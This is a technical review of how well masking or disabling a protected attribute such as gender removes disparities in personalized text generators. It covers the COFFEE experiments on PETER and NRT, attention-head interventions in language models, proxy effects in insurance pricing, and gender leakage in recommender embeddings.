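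Caching is another source of error. To save time, a generator stores the keys and values of earlier positions, which later words use for attention. In the two-layer PETER, the user's stored vectors for layer one come from the user embedding alone. Those for layer two come from the output of layer one, which already contains attribute information if the mask was off. Removing only the attribute's own entry from the cache leaves that information in the user's layer-two vectors. The engineer has to clear the cache and process the attribute, user and item tokens again with the mask on.

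Some newer models combine attention with layers that compress all earlier tokens into one running state, which an attention mask does not affect. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) tested whether masking could make these models forget a record they had already processed. In all 360 combinations tested, the next-token probabilities still differed from those of a model that had never stored the record. Restoring a state saved before the record and reprocessing the remaining text left no difference. For a protected attribute, this means keeping it out of the running state from the start.

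The most useful check is to switch the attribute value and compare the probabilities of every possible next word. With the mask on, an engineer runs the same user and item once as male and once as female. The probabilities should be identical if the hardware and settings are the same. Comparing only the finished texts is less sensitive, because Wang and colleagues' generator picks each word from the five most probable ones, and a small change in probability may leave the picks unchanged. The engineer should also run the test with the mask off, because if the probabilities still match, the test is probably not changing the input that the model uses.

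This comparison would reveal an attribute weight set to zero after the softmax, a layer left unmasked, or an old cache. It can't detect gender encoded in the user embedding, because that embedding is the same in both runs.

### An early test on classifiers

Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, used attention to make classifiers fairer without retraining them. Their model gives each input feature an embedding and an attention weight, then bases its prediction on the weighted mix. The features do not attend to one another, so an attribute's embedding cannot influence the prediction through another feature's position, as it can through the user position in PETER.

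Their algorithm first sets the attention weight of one feature to zero for everyone and measures the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. If the difference shrinks or stays the same, the algorithm marks the feature as unfair. After testing every feature this way, it multiplies the weights of all the marked features by a factor between zero and one:

$$w_k\leftarrow r\,w_k,\qquad 0\le r<1$$

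An operator can choose a smaller *r* for more fairness or a larger one for more accuracy. The algorithm changes the weights after the softmax and does not renormalize them, so even with *r* = 0, a removed feature can still influence the prediction through the size of the other weights, as in the table above.

Mehrabi and colleagues also built an artificial dataset to show what happens when a correlated feature remains. Its protected attribute matches a second feature for 90% of people. The outcome depends only on the second feature, and is positive for 70% of people who have it and 30% of those who don't. Removing the protected attribute had little effect on fairness or accuracy, while removing the second feature sharply reduced the bias but also eliminated much of the accuracy.

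The result follows from how the data were built. A classifier that follows the second feature is right 70% of the time, and no classifier can do better. It gives a positive prediction to 90% of one group and 10% of the other, a gap of 80 percentage points, although it never uses the protected attribute. The true outcomes differ by only 32 points, 66% against 34%. In a review generator, the user embedding can act as the second feature, and masking the user token as well would make the explanations impersonal.

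On census data, the features that increased unfairness included marital status and family relationship, both correlated with sex. Setting the weights of all the marked features to zero left a gap of only 1.2 points in predictions of high income, with an accuracy of 77%. But about 76% of the people in that dataset have low incomes, so always predicting a low income would be almost as accurate.

The method worked better on text. Mehrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nurses from dentists using short biographies, then reduced its attention to names and gendered words at test time. They measured the gap in true positive rates, which for nurses is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses that the classifier correctly identifies. They compared the result with that of a model trained on biographies with the same words hidden.

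| Model | Gap for nurses | Gap for dentists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1905 | 0.0474 | 0.958 |
| Less attention to gendered words at test time | 0.0251 | 0.0202 | 0.951 |
| Gendered words hidden before training | 0.0616 | 0.0380 | 0.946 |

The improvement for nurses is large compared with the variation between runs, but the improvement for dentists is about one standard deviation. Reducing attention after training left smaller gaps than hiding the words beforehand. This fits the argument for training with the attribute and masking it later, although the variation between runs also makes this comparison uncertain.

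The task favored masking. When a biography contains "R.N.", for registered nurse, that is nearly enough to identify the person's occupation, so the classifier can do without gender and gains little from weaker cues. A generator that imitates a user's writing has no such decisive evidence.

### Recent work on language models

For large language models, researchers have more often disabled whole attention heads than blocked attention to particular words. Disabling a head removes everything it passes on, whether or not it relates to gender, while the other heads can still attend to the word "woman". This method therefore does not guarantee a counterfactual gap of zero.

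In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested different ways to choose the heads. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, 2025) searched for combinations of heads to switch off and reduced gender bias by up to 40%. It used a smaller network to predict the effect of each combination, because testing them all on a large model would take too much computation. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) replaced the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their averages, which lowered a measure of biased choices from 34% to 27%.

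Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They identified attention heads that contributed strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones, and set those heads' outputs to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that another language model judged unfair fell from 57.9% to 28.5%. Switching off random heads instead raised the share to 68.1%.

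The judge counted a refusal as fair, so part of the improvement could come from models that declined to answer more often. Asking the unmodified Llama model to think step by step lowered the share further than the head mask did, to 22.1%. The same instruction also did better in Qwen2.5 7B, where the share was 3.5%, compared with 10.8% under the head mask.

Removing only part of an attention head's output can do less damage than zeroing the whole head. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, used pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" to estimate the four directions in which each head's output changed most, then subtracted those directions from the output of 20 heads. In the older model GPT-2, this reduced the difference in the model's confidence between the two pronouns from 15.3 to 9.8 points. Zeroing whole heads reduced the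 difference about as much, to 10.5 points, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 71 to 96, while partial removal raised it to 76. Jahan used the same sentences to choose the heads and to measure the result, so the method may do less well on other text.

Disabling the part of a model that stores a stereotype may not change the model's behavior. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that after about 5% of the units in GPT-2 Small were switched off, a stereotype detector trained on the model's internal activity did no better than guessing. But zeroing the units most closely linked to stereotypes in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B hardly changed the models' preference for stereotyped sentences.

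Other methods redistribute attention. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) makes a classifier's attention more even or more concentrated after training. Whether evening or concentrating it helps depends on the dataset and the model, and the classifier can still read every token. In image models, *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) found that a person's demographic attributes could still be read from the model's output after a text prompt steered attention away from that person.

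*Fine-tuning LLMs with Cross-Attention-based Weight Decay for Bias Mitigation* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2025) targets demographic words more directly, but its method requires further training. The method adds a layer that compares each word of the input with a short reference list, such as "he" and "she", and multiplies the strongest 40% of the resulting attention weights by 0.2. The model then combines this layer's output with its ordinary representation of the text, which still contains whatever the model took from "he" or "she". The method therefore discourages the use of gender but does not block it.

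Haque and colleagues trained two Llama models on biographies with and without the extra layer. The gendered-word score below measures how often the generated text contains gendered words. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Model | Gendered-word score without → with the layer | Perplexity without → with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.860 → 0.340 | 15.4 → 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.895 → 0.550 | 19.9 → 47.0 |

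A second measure, of gender associations between words, fell from 0.582 to 0.194 in Llama 2 but stayed at 0.64 in Llama 3. The gendered-word score in Llama 2 also didn't change steadily with the strength of the reduction. It was 0.315, 0.176, 0.340, 0.125 and 0.410 at multipliers of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A more regular pattern would be likely if weaker attention to gender were the main cause of the improvement. Text with fewer gendered words could also still differ in quality between men and women.

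Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, leave attention alone and work with two versions of the prompt. In the second version, neutral placeholders stand in for identity words, one for each original token, so that the other words keep their positions. At each step, the method blends the scores that the model gives to possible next words:

$$\hat z=(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,z_{\text{neutral}}$$

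The method then restricts the choice to words that are reasonably probable both in the blend and after the neutral prompt. Across six models, standard bias scores fell by 30% to 55%, with less than 11% extra computation. The content of the replaced words loses all direct influence only when λ = 1, because the generator then works from the neutral prompt alone. Even then, the number of placeholders can differ between identities. The method also acts only on words that a user or a detection program has marked, so a cue that neither recognizes appears unchanged in both versions of the prompt.

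## How much disparity remained when the attribute was disabled in review generators

Only one experiment seems to have disabled a protected attribute in a personalized text generator and then measured the remaining gap between groups. Wang and colleagues ran it as a comparison for COFFEE, their training method. They released the paper in 2022 and presented a revised version at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in December 2023.

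Both generators, PETER and NRT, are small and predate current language models. They were trained only on the reviews, without the general pretraining that large language models receive, so the results may not carry over to those models.

### The reviews and the two generators

| Dataset | Users | Items | Reviews | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games (Amazon video games) | 9,511 | 5,173 | 59,374 | User's gender, guessed from the name |
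| Movies (Amazon films and TV) | 28,001 | 12,888 | 265,646 | User's gender, guessed from the name |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 35,714 | 24,900 | 1,499,291 | Restaurant's price range |

On Yelp the attribute is the restaurant's price range, so any proxy influence would come mainly through the restaurant embedding. Wang and colleagues used three ranges, merging the few most expensive restaurants into the range below. They argue that a platform should not describe a restaurant in less detail because it charges less for equally good food. But some of the Yelp gap may be legitimate, because a long tasting menu may give reviewers more to describe than a meal at a taco stand.

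The researchers kept only review sentences that mentioned at least one feature of the item. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The quality measure here is feature coverage.

In one example from the paper, a user named Chadwick had described a game controller's build, comfort and price, while a user named Noemi had written only that it was great and arrived as expected. The original PETER model generated three sentences about the controller and the console for Chadwick, and "the controller worked very well" for Noemi.

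Wang and colleagues trained two versions of each generator, the original (RAW) and one with a separate attribute input (ATTR). They then disabled that input in the trained ATTR model during generation (NATTR). In PETER they masked attention to the attribute token, and in NRT they replaced the attribute embedding with random numbers. Each result is an average over three runs. The tables give no standard deviations, so small differences could be due to chance.

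### The group gap before and after disabling

| Generator and dataset | Gap with attribute active (ATTR) | Gap with attribute disabled (NATTR) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER, Games | 1.40 | 0.63 | 45% |
| PETER, Movies | 0.37 | 0.27 | 73% |
| PETER, Yelp | 0.64 | 0.32 | 50% |
| NRT, Games | 1.65 | 0.12 | 7% |
| NRT, Movies | 0.48 | 0.33 | 69% |
| NRT, Yelp | 0.50 | 0.19 | 38% |

Disabling the attribute reduced the gap in features per explanation in all six cases, but 7% to 73% of the gap remained, depending on the case. For text length, 9% to 83% of the gap remained across the six cases. In PETER on Games, for example, the difference in length between men's and women's explanations fell from 6.81 words to 3.24.

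Wang and colleagues do not report a counterfactual gap for the disabled models, because no attribute input is left to switch. Another of their measures, Grp-CF, helps to show whether the remaining gap is proxy influence. They switched the attribute for everyone in a group, with the ATTR model, and recorded how far the group's average coverage moved. If the switch moves both groups by the same amount, giving everyone a common replacement should reduce the group gap by exactly that amount:

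$$\text{gap after disabling}\approx\text{gap before}-\text{shift in a group's average when its attribute is switched}$$

In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, the expected gap is 6 − 2 = 4. For PETER on Games, the shift was 0.75, so the expected gap is 1.40 − 0.75 = 0.65, and the measured gap was 0.63. On Movies, both gaps are 0.27. For NRT, the expected gaps are 0.19 on Games and 0.34 on Movies, and the measured gaps were 0.12 and 0.33.

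If a mask had let part of the attribute through, the gap would probably have been larger than the formula predicts. The close match on Games and Movies is therefore indirect evidence that PETER's mask worked and that the remaining gap there comes from proxies. On Yelp, the measured gaps were 0.32 for PETER and 0.19 for NRT, higher than the formula's 0.20 and 0.08. With three price ranges, the formula gives only a lower limit, because the attribute input and the restaurant embeddings may favor different ranges. That could explain the higher measured gaps, but so could a small leak of the attribute.

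### Why most of the gap survived on Movies

On Movies, disabling the gender input left about 70% of the group gap in both generators. The input had contributed little to that gap. Switching it moved a group's average by 0.10 features in PETER and 0.14 in NRT, less than a third of the gap in each case. On Games and Yelp, switching it moved the average by 54% to 88% of the gap.

A difference in training may explain this. Wang and colleagues could train the ATTR models with an adversary, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the user embedding (or from the restaurant embedding, on Yelp). The generator is penalized when the classifier succeeds, which pushes information about gender out of the user embedding and leaves the attribute input to carry it. The penalty had a weight of 0.5 on Games and Yelp but 0 on Movies, so the adversary was off on the dataset where disabling the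 attribute reduced disparity least.

This is suggestive at best, because the adversary was off for only one of the three datasets. The datasets also differ in how much text there is for each embedding, with about 6 reviews per user in Games, 9 per user in Movies, and 60 per restaurant in Yelp. More text could let an embedding encode the attribute better, but if that were the main cause, the largest share of the disparity should have remained on Yelp. The researchers also tuned their settings on validation data, so they may have chosen an adversary weight of 0 because of something particular to Movies, such as its smaller gap.

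The user embeddings on Movies contained gender information that an adversary could remove. When Wang and colleagues applied an adversary to PETER without a separate attribute input, the gap on Movies fell from 0.57 to 0.26. To test directly whether the adversary explains the difference between Movies and Games, one could train the ATTR model on Movies twice, with adversary weights of 0 and 0.5, and disable the attribute in both. If it does, an operator who only adds a gender token to ordinary training should expect results closer to those on Movies than on Games.

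### Comparison with the original models and with retraining

| Generator and dataset | Original model (RAW) | Attribute disabled (NATTR) | Adversary alone | COFFEE trained on coverage | COFFEE trained on coverage and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETER, Games | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| PETER, Movies | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| PETER, Yelp | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
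| NRT, Games | 1.42 | 0.12 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| NRT, Movies | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| NRT, Yelp | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Adding the attribute input raised the group gap in four of the six cases, for instance from 1.18 to 1.40 in PETER on Games. In those cases, part of the reduction from disabling the input only reversed the increase from adding it. With the input disabled, the models still had between 8% and 72% of the original models' gap. An operator whose generator has no attribute input would have to retrain it with one before using this method.

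In PETER, disabling the attribute left almost the same gap as training with an adversary alone, with a difference of at most 0.04 features on every dataset. Disabling did no more damage to the text overall than the adversary did. On Yelp, ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with the user's own review, was 18.53 with the attribute disabled and 17.25 with the adversary. In NRT, the adversary barely reduced the gap on Games, but it left a smaller gap than disabling did on Movies.

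COFFEE fine-tunes the ATTR model to reduce the change in quality when the attribute switches. It left the smallest gap in every row of the table when trained on coverage and length together. In both generators, training it on coverage alone left a larger gap on Games than disabling the attribute did.

Training on both measures worked better than COFFEE's objective would suggest. If fine-tuning had removed only the effect of switching the attribute, the formula above would predict a gap of about 0.65 for PETER on Games, but the measured gap was 0.08. The training must also have weakened the influence of proxies, perhaps by making coverage more similar across users.

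Wang and colleagues also removed explanations from the training data until the difference between the groups' average coverage was less than a tenth of its original size. This took out under 2% of the Amazon data, but PETER's gap on Games fell only from 1.18 to 1.13. A few very detailed reviews may account for much of the difference in averages, in which case removing them would leave the typical review as it was. On Yelp, the same procedure reduced the gap from 0.51 to 0.09 but removed up to 18% of the data.

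### What disabling cost in text quality

The next table shows ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of a generated review with that of the user's own review. Higher is better for both.

| Generator and dataset | ROUGE-1, active → disabled | BERTScore, active → disabled |
|---|---|---|
| PETER, Games | 17.73 → 16.55 | 14.08 → 12.72 |
| PETER, Movies | 17.43 → 17.35 | 19.72 → 19.34 |
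| PETER, Yelp | 18.83 → 18.53 | 19.81 → 19.75 |
| NRT, Games | 18.94 → 13.07 | 13.84 → 11.11 |
| NRT, Movies | 18.68 → 15.90 | 19.21 → 16.57 |
| NRT, Yelp | 18.92 → 15.89 | 19.74 → 17.26 |

The losses were much larger in NRT than in PETER. Wang and colleagues tested random vectors only in NRT and masking only in PETER, so the difference could be due to the method, the architecture, or both. Running NRT with a gentler replacement, the mean of the two learned vectors, would help separate these explanations.

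NRT's BLEU-4 score, which counts matching four-word sequences, rose on all three datasets, for instance from 1.85 to 2.23 on Yelp. Stock phrases could explain why BLEU-4 rose while ROUGE-1 fell. Li and colleagues, who designed NRT, give "This is a great product for a great price" as an example of its output, and phrases like that match many people's reviews.

A generator that ignored its inputs would write the same kind of text for everyone and show no group gap, so damage to the text could make a model look fairer. Such damage probably explains little of the result for NRT on Games, where the formula predicts a gap of 0.19 without damage and the measured gap was 0.12. It could explain somewhat more of the result for length, where the predicted gap is 1.12 words and the measured gap was 0.78.

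Average feature coverage in NRT also fell, from 6.23 to 5.83 on Games, from 5.07 to 4.75 on Movies and from 3.22 to 3.04 on Yelp. On Games, women's explanations still gained features if men wrote more than about a quarter of the test reviews, because the gender gap shrank by 1.53 features while the overall average fell by only 0.40. On Movies, the average fell by 0.32 and the gap by only 0.15. If men stayed ahead there, women's explanations lost between 0.17 and 0.32 features on average and men's lost 0.15 more, so the gap narrowed without any gain for women.

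Replacing the price embedding with random numbers can also make NRT's star-rating predictions less accurate. Their typical error rose from 1.10 to 1.44 stars on Yelp, but hardly changed on the Amazon datasets. Engineers who disable an attribute should therefore check all of the model's outputs, including those they didn't mean to change.

### How much the attribute mattered to individuals

The group gap understates how much the attribute input affected individual users. In PETER on Games, switching a user's gender in the ATTR model changed coverage by 2.68 features on average. Wang and colleagues report that the change exceeded one feature for more than 92% of users. Switching gender for a whole group changed the group's average by only 0.75 features. Taken at face value, these figures imply that roughly a third of the total change came from cases where the male setting produced fewer features,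 against the general pattern.

Some of the 2.68 is sampling noise, because each mean comes from only three texts. COFFEE's results give a rough estimate of the noise. After training on coverage and length, its counterfactual gap on Games was still 1.15, although switching a group changed the average by only 0.01. If all of that 1.15 were noise, similar noise in the ATTR model would make only about half of the changes larger than one feature. On Movies, the counterfactual gap was 1.47 for the ATTR model and 1.16 for COFFEE, so most of the apparent effect on individuals there may be noise.

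The counterfactual gap for NRT on Games, 6.70 features, is hard to believe and may be a misprint. It exceeds the model's average coverage of 6.23. The gap in words is also only 2.3 times the gap in features, compared with 4.4 to 6.7 times in the other five ATTR models.

### Later studies with large language models

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between an active and a disabled attribute input in a larger generator, though several have measured related differences. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations* (2023) compared the length of explanations for men and women in a film-rating dataset. All five models wrote more for women, the reverse of the pattern in COFFEE. LLaMA averaged 85.3 words for women and 79.0 for men, while GPT-4 averaged 76.6 and 75.6. The direction of the gap in COFFEE therefore can't be assumed for other models,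 and the longer explanations for women weren't necessarily better.

Differences between individual texts can also cancel out in large language models. For *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) collected real questions about education, jobs, money and health from online forums and added the asker's gender, producing about 870 gendered questions. Within each category, they found no significant difference in the amount of information that men and women received. On most single questions, however, a language model judge found substantial differences, some in favor of men and some in favor of women. Two answers to an identical prompt also differ, so it is uncertain how much of these differences gender causes.

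Islam (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, studied persuasive messages about climate change and vaccination written by a seven-billion-parameter model. The prompts stated the reader's gender and age group, and each matched pair of prompts differed in only one of the two. Islam retrained the model on revised messages instead of disabling the attribute. No training method did best on all the tests, which covered persuasive style, formality, emotion, word associations and how well the message suited its reader.

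COFFEE's results also depend on which measure is used in training. For PETER on the Games dataset, training on coverage alone left a length gap of 3.99 words, more than the 3.24 words that remained after only disabling the attribute. Training on length alone reduced the length gap to 1.09 words and the coverage gap to 0.11 features.

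## Why user embeddings and other inputs can still carry the attribute

When Wang and colleagues disabled the attribute input in their review generators, between 7% and 73% of the group gap remained. Other inputs that correlate with the attribute can preserve such a gap. How much of the gap they preserve depends partly on whether the model had the attribute during training. This dependence is easiest to see with inputs that are fixed in advance, because user embeddings change as the model learns.

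### Fixed inputs

Suppose that the number of features in a user's text is exactly

$$Q=2+a+x$$

The protected attribute *a* is 1 for half of the users (group A) and 0 for the other half (group B). The other input, *x*, is 1 for users whose past reviews were long, who make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Group A averages 2 + 1 + 0.8 = 3.8 features and group B averages 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2. The attribute contributes 1 to the gap of 1.6, and *x* contributes 0.6.

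A model trained on both inputs learns the correct coefficient of 1 for each. If an engineer then sets *a* to 0.5 for everyone, the attribute's contribution disappears, but a gap of 0.6 remains.

A model trained without *a* has only *x* to go on. Its best prediction for each value of *x* is the average quality among users with that value:

$$E[Q\mid x]=2+P(a=1\mid x)+x$$

The groups are equally large, so 80% of the users with *x* = 1 belong to group A, as do 20% of those with *x* = 0. The predictions are 2 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.8 for *x* = 1 and 2 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.2 for *x* = 0. The coefficient of *x* has grown from 1 to 1.6 because *x* is now also a proxy for the missing attribute. Since *x* = 1 is 60 percentage points more common in group A, the gap between the groups' average predictions is 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96.

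| User | Share of own group | True quality | Trained with *a*, then disabled | Trained without *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, *x* = 1 | 80% | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Group A, *x* = 0 | 20% | 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Group B, *x* = 1 | 20% | 3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Group B, *x* = 0 | 80% | 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| **Gap between group averages** | | **1.6** | **0.6** | **0.96** |

More generally, let *r* be the difference between the groups in how common *x* is. The full gap is 1 + *r*. Disabling the attribute at inference leaves a gap of *r*, and training without it leaves *r*(1 + *r*). As *r* approaches 1, a model trained without the attribute reproduces almost the whole gap.

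The value 0.5 does not affect the remaining gap here, because the formula only adds its terms. If quality were instead 2 + *a* + *x* + *ax*, setting *a* to a common value *s* would leave a gap of 0.6(1 + *s*). The gap would be 0.6 if the engineer treated everyone as a member of group B (*s* = 0) and 1.2 if the engineer treated everyone as a member of group A (*s* = 1).

### The same calculation in insurance

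Statisticians developed ways to remove proxy effects from prices and eligibility scores before anyone tried this on text. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method that eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than banning every suspicious variable. They illustrated it with data from a US program that profiles unemployed workers. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) developed essentially the same procedure for insurers, which EU law requires to charge men and women equal prices.

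Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the expected cost of a customer with characteristics *x* and protected attribute *a*. An insurer that simply ignores *a* charges what Lindholm and colleagues call the unawareness price:

$$\sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

The factor $P(a\mid x)$ is a guess at the customer's attribute from their other characteristics. Nobody has to program this guess. As *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out, it is implicit in the definition of the price. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for every customer:

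$$\sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P^*(a)$$

The usual choice for $P^*(a)$ is each group's share of all customers, although *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) also allows another distribution with a social justification. In the example above, the unawareness price corresponds to the model trained without *a*, and the discrimination-free price to the model trained with *a* and then run with *a* disabled.

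Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented health insurance portfolio in which women make up 85% of smokers but 45% of all customers. Women also claim more often than men, whether or not they smoke. Ignoring gender gives an expected 0.229 claims per smoker, partly because most smokers are women. Averaging the rates for female and male smokers, with women weighted at their 45% share of all customers, lowers this to 0.200.

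In their figures, women make 22.7 claims per 100 policies and men 16.0, a difference of 6.7. With prices that ignore gender, the average woman's expected claims exceed the average man's by 2.3 per 100. With discrimination-free prices, the difference is 0.7, which remains because a larger share of the women smoke.

Insurance researchers use "proxy discrimination" only for the model's implicit guess at the protected attribute. In the example with *a* and *x*, that guess accounts for 0.36 of the 0.96, and *x* itself contributes the other 0.6. Proxy influence, as defined for text generators, includes both parts. Lindholm and colleagues deliberately keep *x*'s own contribution. For example, diabetes predicts medical costs directly and is also more common in some ethnic groups, so they would leave it in the model and only stop it from standing in for ethnicity. A customer's native language, by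 contrast, may predict claims almost entirely through its correlation with race.

Training with the attribute and then disabling it gives different results in these two cases. If *x* were like native language, with no effect of its own, quality would be 2 + *a*. Disabling *a* would remove the whole gap, while a model trained without *a* would still give *x* a coefficient of 0.6, leaving a gap of 0.36.

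The approach does not guarantee equal outcomes, though. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, constructed a model that has no proxy discrimination but fails three popular tests of fairness between groups. The formula also doesn't determine whether the remaining 0.6 is acceptable, so people must decide that separately.

The implicit guess can greatly affect decisions. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie studied algorithms for deciding which defendants to detain before trial in New York City. They found that nearly all commonly used designs included variables correlated with race, and that the resulting proxy effects disadvantaged Black defendants. Eliminating those effects substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

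All of this requires data on people from both groups who share the same *x*. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. No man holds one, so a price that averages over both genders must rest on an assumption that nobody can check. User embeddings are the extreme case, because each belongs to one person with one recorded gender.

### How training divides a person between two vectors

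Consider an illustration in which a generator's feature count for user *k* is the sum of an attribute term, shared by everyone of the same gender, and a term for that user alone:

$$Q_k=t_{a(k)}+u_k$$

Training compares only the sum with the user's reviews. If some amount *c* moves from the female attribute term into the user term of every woman, no prediction changes. In the example of Anna and Ben, Anna received 2 features and Ben 8 with their recorded genders. Many different models produce exactly those numbers:

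| Attribute term, male / female | Ben's user term | Anna's user term | Features, attribute active (Ben / Anna) | Features, attribute term set to 0 (Ben / Anna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
| +1 / −1 | 7 | 3 | 8 / 2 | 7 / 3 |
| +3 / −3 | 5 | 5 | 8 / 2 | 5 / 5 |
| +4 / −4 | 4 | 6 | 8 / 2 | 4 / 6 |

These models fit the reviews equally well and write equally detailed texts while the attribute is active. Disabling it leaves the difference unchanged in one model, removes it entirely in another and reverses it in the third. The training data alone therefore don't determine what disabling the attribute removes.

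Other aspects of training can break the tie. Many models add a penalty on large parameter values, often the sum of their squares. Suppose that a group of *n* users differs from the overall average by *g*, that the model stores the overall average separately, and that every other term carries the same squared penalty. If each user term absorbs *c* of the group's difference, the attribute term has to hold the rest, *g* − *c*. The penalty that depends on this split is

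$$(g-c)^2+n\,c^2$$

Differences between individuals within the group sum to zero, so they don't affect the best choice of *c*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c=\frac{g}{n+1}$$

With 1,000 users in each group, the attribute term holds 99.9% of the difference, because storing it once adds far less to the penalty than storing it 1,000 times. Disabling the attribute would then remove nearly the whole gap. Moderate changes in the penalty don't alter this result much. To leave half of the difference in the user terms, the penalty on the attribute term would have to be *n* times as heavy as the penalty on each user term. Plain gradient descent without a penalty gives the same split if all of these terms start at zero, since every user in the group pushes the attribute term but only a user's own reviews push their user term.

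A split like this removes more than the attribute's own effect. Suppose the model in the example with *a* and *x* has a free term for each user and no separate input for *x*. The attribute term then absorbs almost the entire gap of 1.6, including the 0.6 that came from *x*. Disabling it brings both groups to an average of about 3 features, but people with the same habits receive different quality. A member of group A with long past reviews gets 3.2 features, while a member of group B with equally long reviews gets 3.8. This happens because the user terms measure how far each person is from their own group's average, and long reviews are more unusual in group B.

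### Why real generators depart from the illustration

COFFEE's datasets contain thousands of users, so the formula would predict almost no gender gap after the attribute embedding is disabled. On the Movies dataset, about 70% of the gap remained in both generators. Something in these models must therefore keep the group difference out of the attribute embedding or also put it into the other embeddings.

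NRT passes the user and attribute embeddings through a tanh, and PETER passes them through attention, rather than simply adding them. The same attribute embedding can therefore have different effects on different users. Shifting an amount from one embedding to the other changes some of the generated texts, so models that differ by such a shift are not exactly equivalent, although many nearly equivalent solutions may remain.

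Training also affects how the group's difference is split between the attribute term and the user embeddings. Embeddings usually start at random values, and training often stops before the parameters have settled. Some popular optimizers also rescale each parameter's steps, which can reduce the advantage the attribute term gets from being updated on many users' data. If both terms always moved at the same speed, which is the extreme case, each would end up with half of the group's difference.

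The most important departure is probably that a user embedding has to predict a person's words as well as the number of features. Suppose that an interest in a game's story helps the model predict the words of a review, and that this interest is more common among women than men. The user embedding will encode the interest even if the attribute embedding already accounts for the average difference in coverage. Later layers can then use the same information to determine how many features to mention. The interest has the same role as *x*, but it is an unnamed variable that the model learned from the user's history.

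Wang and colleagues acknowledge that giving the attribute its own embedding doesn't guarantee that the user embedding is free of it, so they added the adversary. Its penalty favors solutions in which men's and women's user embeddings look alike, such as the third row of the table for Anna and Ben. But the adversary penalizes only what it can detect. It also can't distinguish a difference that gender causes from an interest that happens to be more common among women, so it penalizes both.

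### Gender and age in recommender embeddings

Recommender systems provide the best evidence of how much user embeddings reveal, because many of them learn such embeddings from ratings, clicks or listening histories. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) showed that the user embeddings of a common recommender can expose private information such as gender and age.

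In a later experiment at Spotify, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a production-level podcast recommender with and without gender as an input, then fitted a linear classifier to the user vectors of 9,500 women and 9,500 men (*Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*). The classifier identified gender correctly for 99.3% of test users when the recommender had received gender and for about 82% when it hadn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the gender signal therefore remained in the user vectors after the input was left out.

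The podcast vectors also lined up along the direction that separated male from female users, though less clearly in the model without gender. In a text generator, an item embedding could carry a similar association. If people of one gender mostly read about certain products, and the model describes those products in less detail, that group can get less detailed text even if the user embedding contains no gender information.

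Two studies measured how much gender information leaked from recommenders that never received gender, then tried to remove that information. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used film ratings from MovieLens and music listening data from Last.fm. It compared adversarial training with a method that adjusts the finished user embeddings until those of men and women have similar distributions, while keeping recommendations close to the originals. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) used adversarial training on a recommender that computes each user vector from the person's history. The table shows how well a new classifier could then predict gender. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for men and women, so guessing scores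 50% even if most users are men.

| Study, data and recommender | Original | After adversarial training | After adjusting finished embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MovieLens 1M, matrix factorization | 76.0% | 55.5% | 50.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, MovieLens 1M, graph network | 71.8% | 55.2% | 50.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Last.fm, matrix factorization | 69.1% | 54.4% | 50.7% |
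| Chen and colleagues, Last.fm, graph network | 68.2% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Escobedo and colleagues, MovieLens 1M | 69.8% | 57.1–59.1% | not tested |
| Escobedo and colleagues, Last.fm | 67.0% | 52.8–53.0% | not tested |

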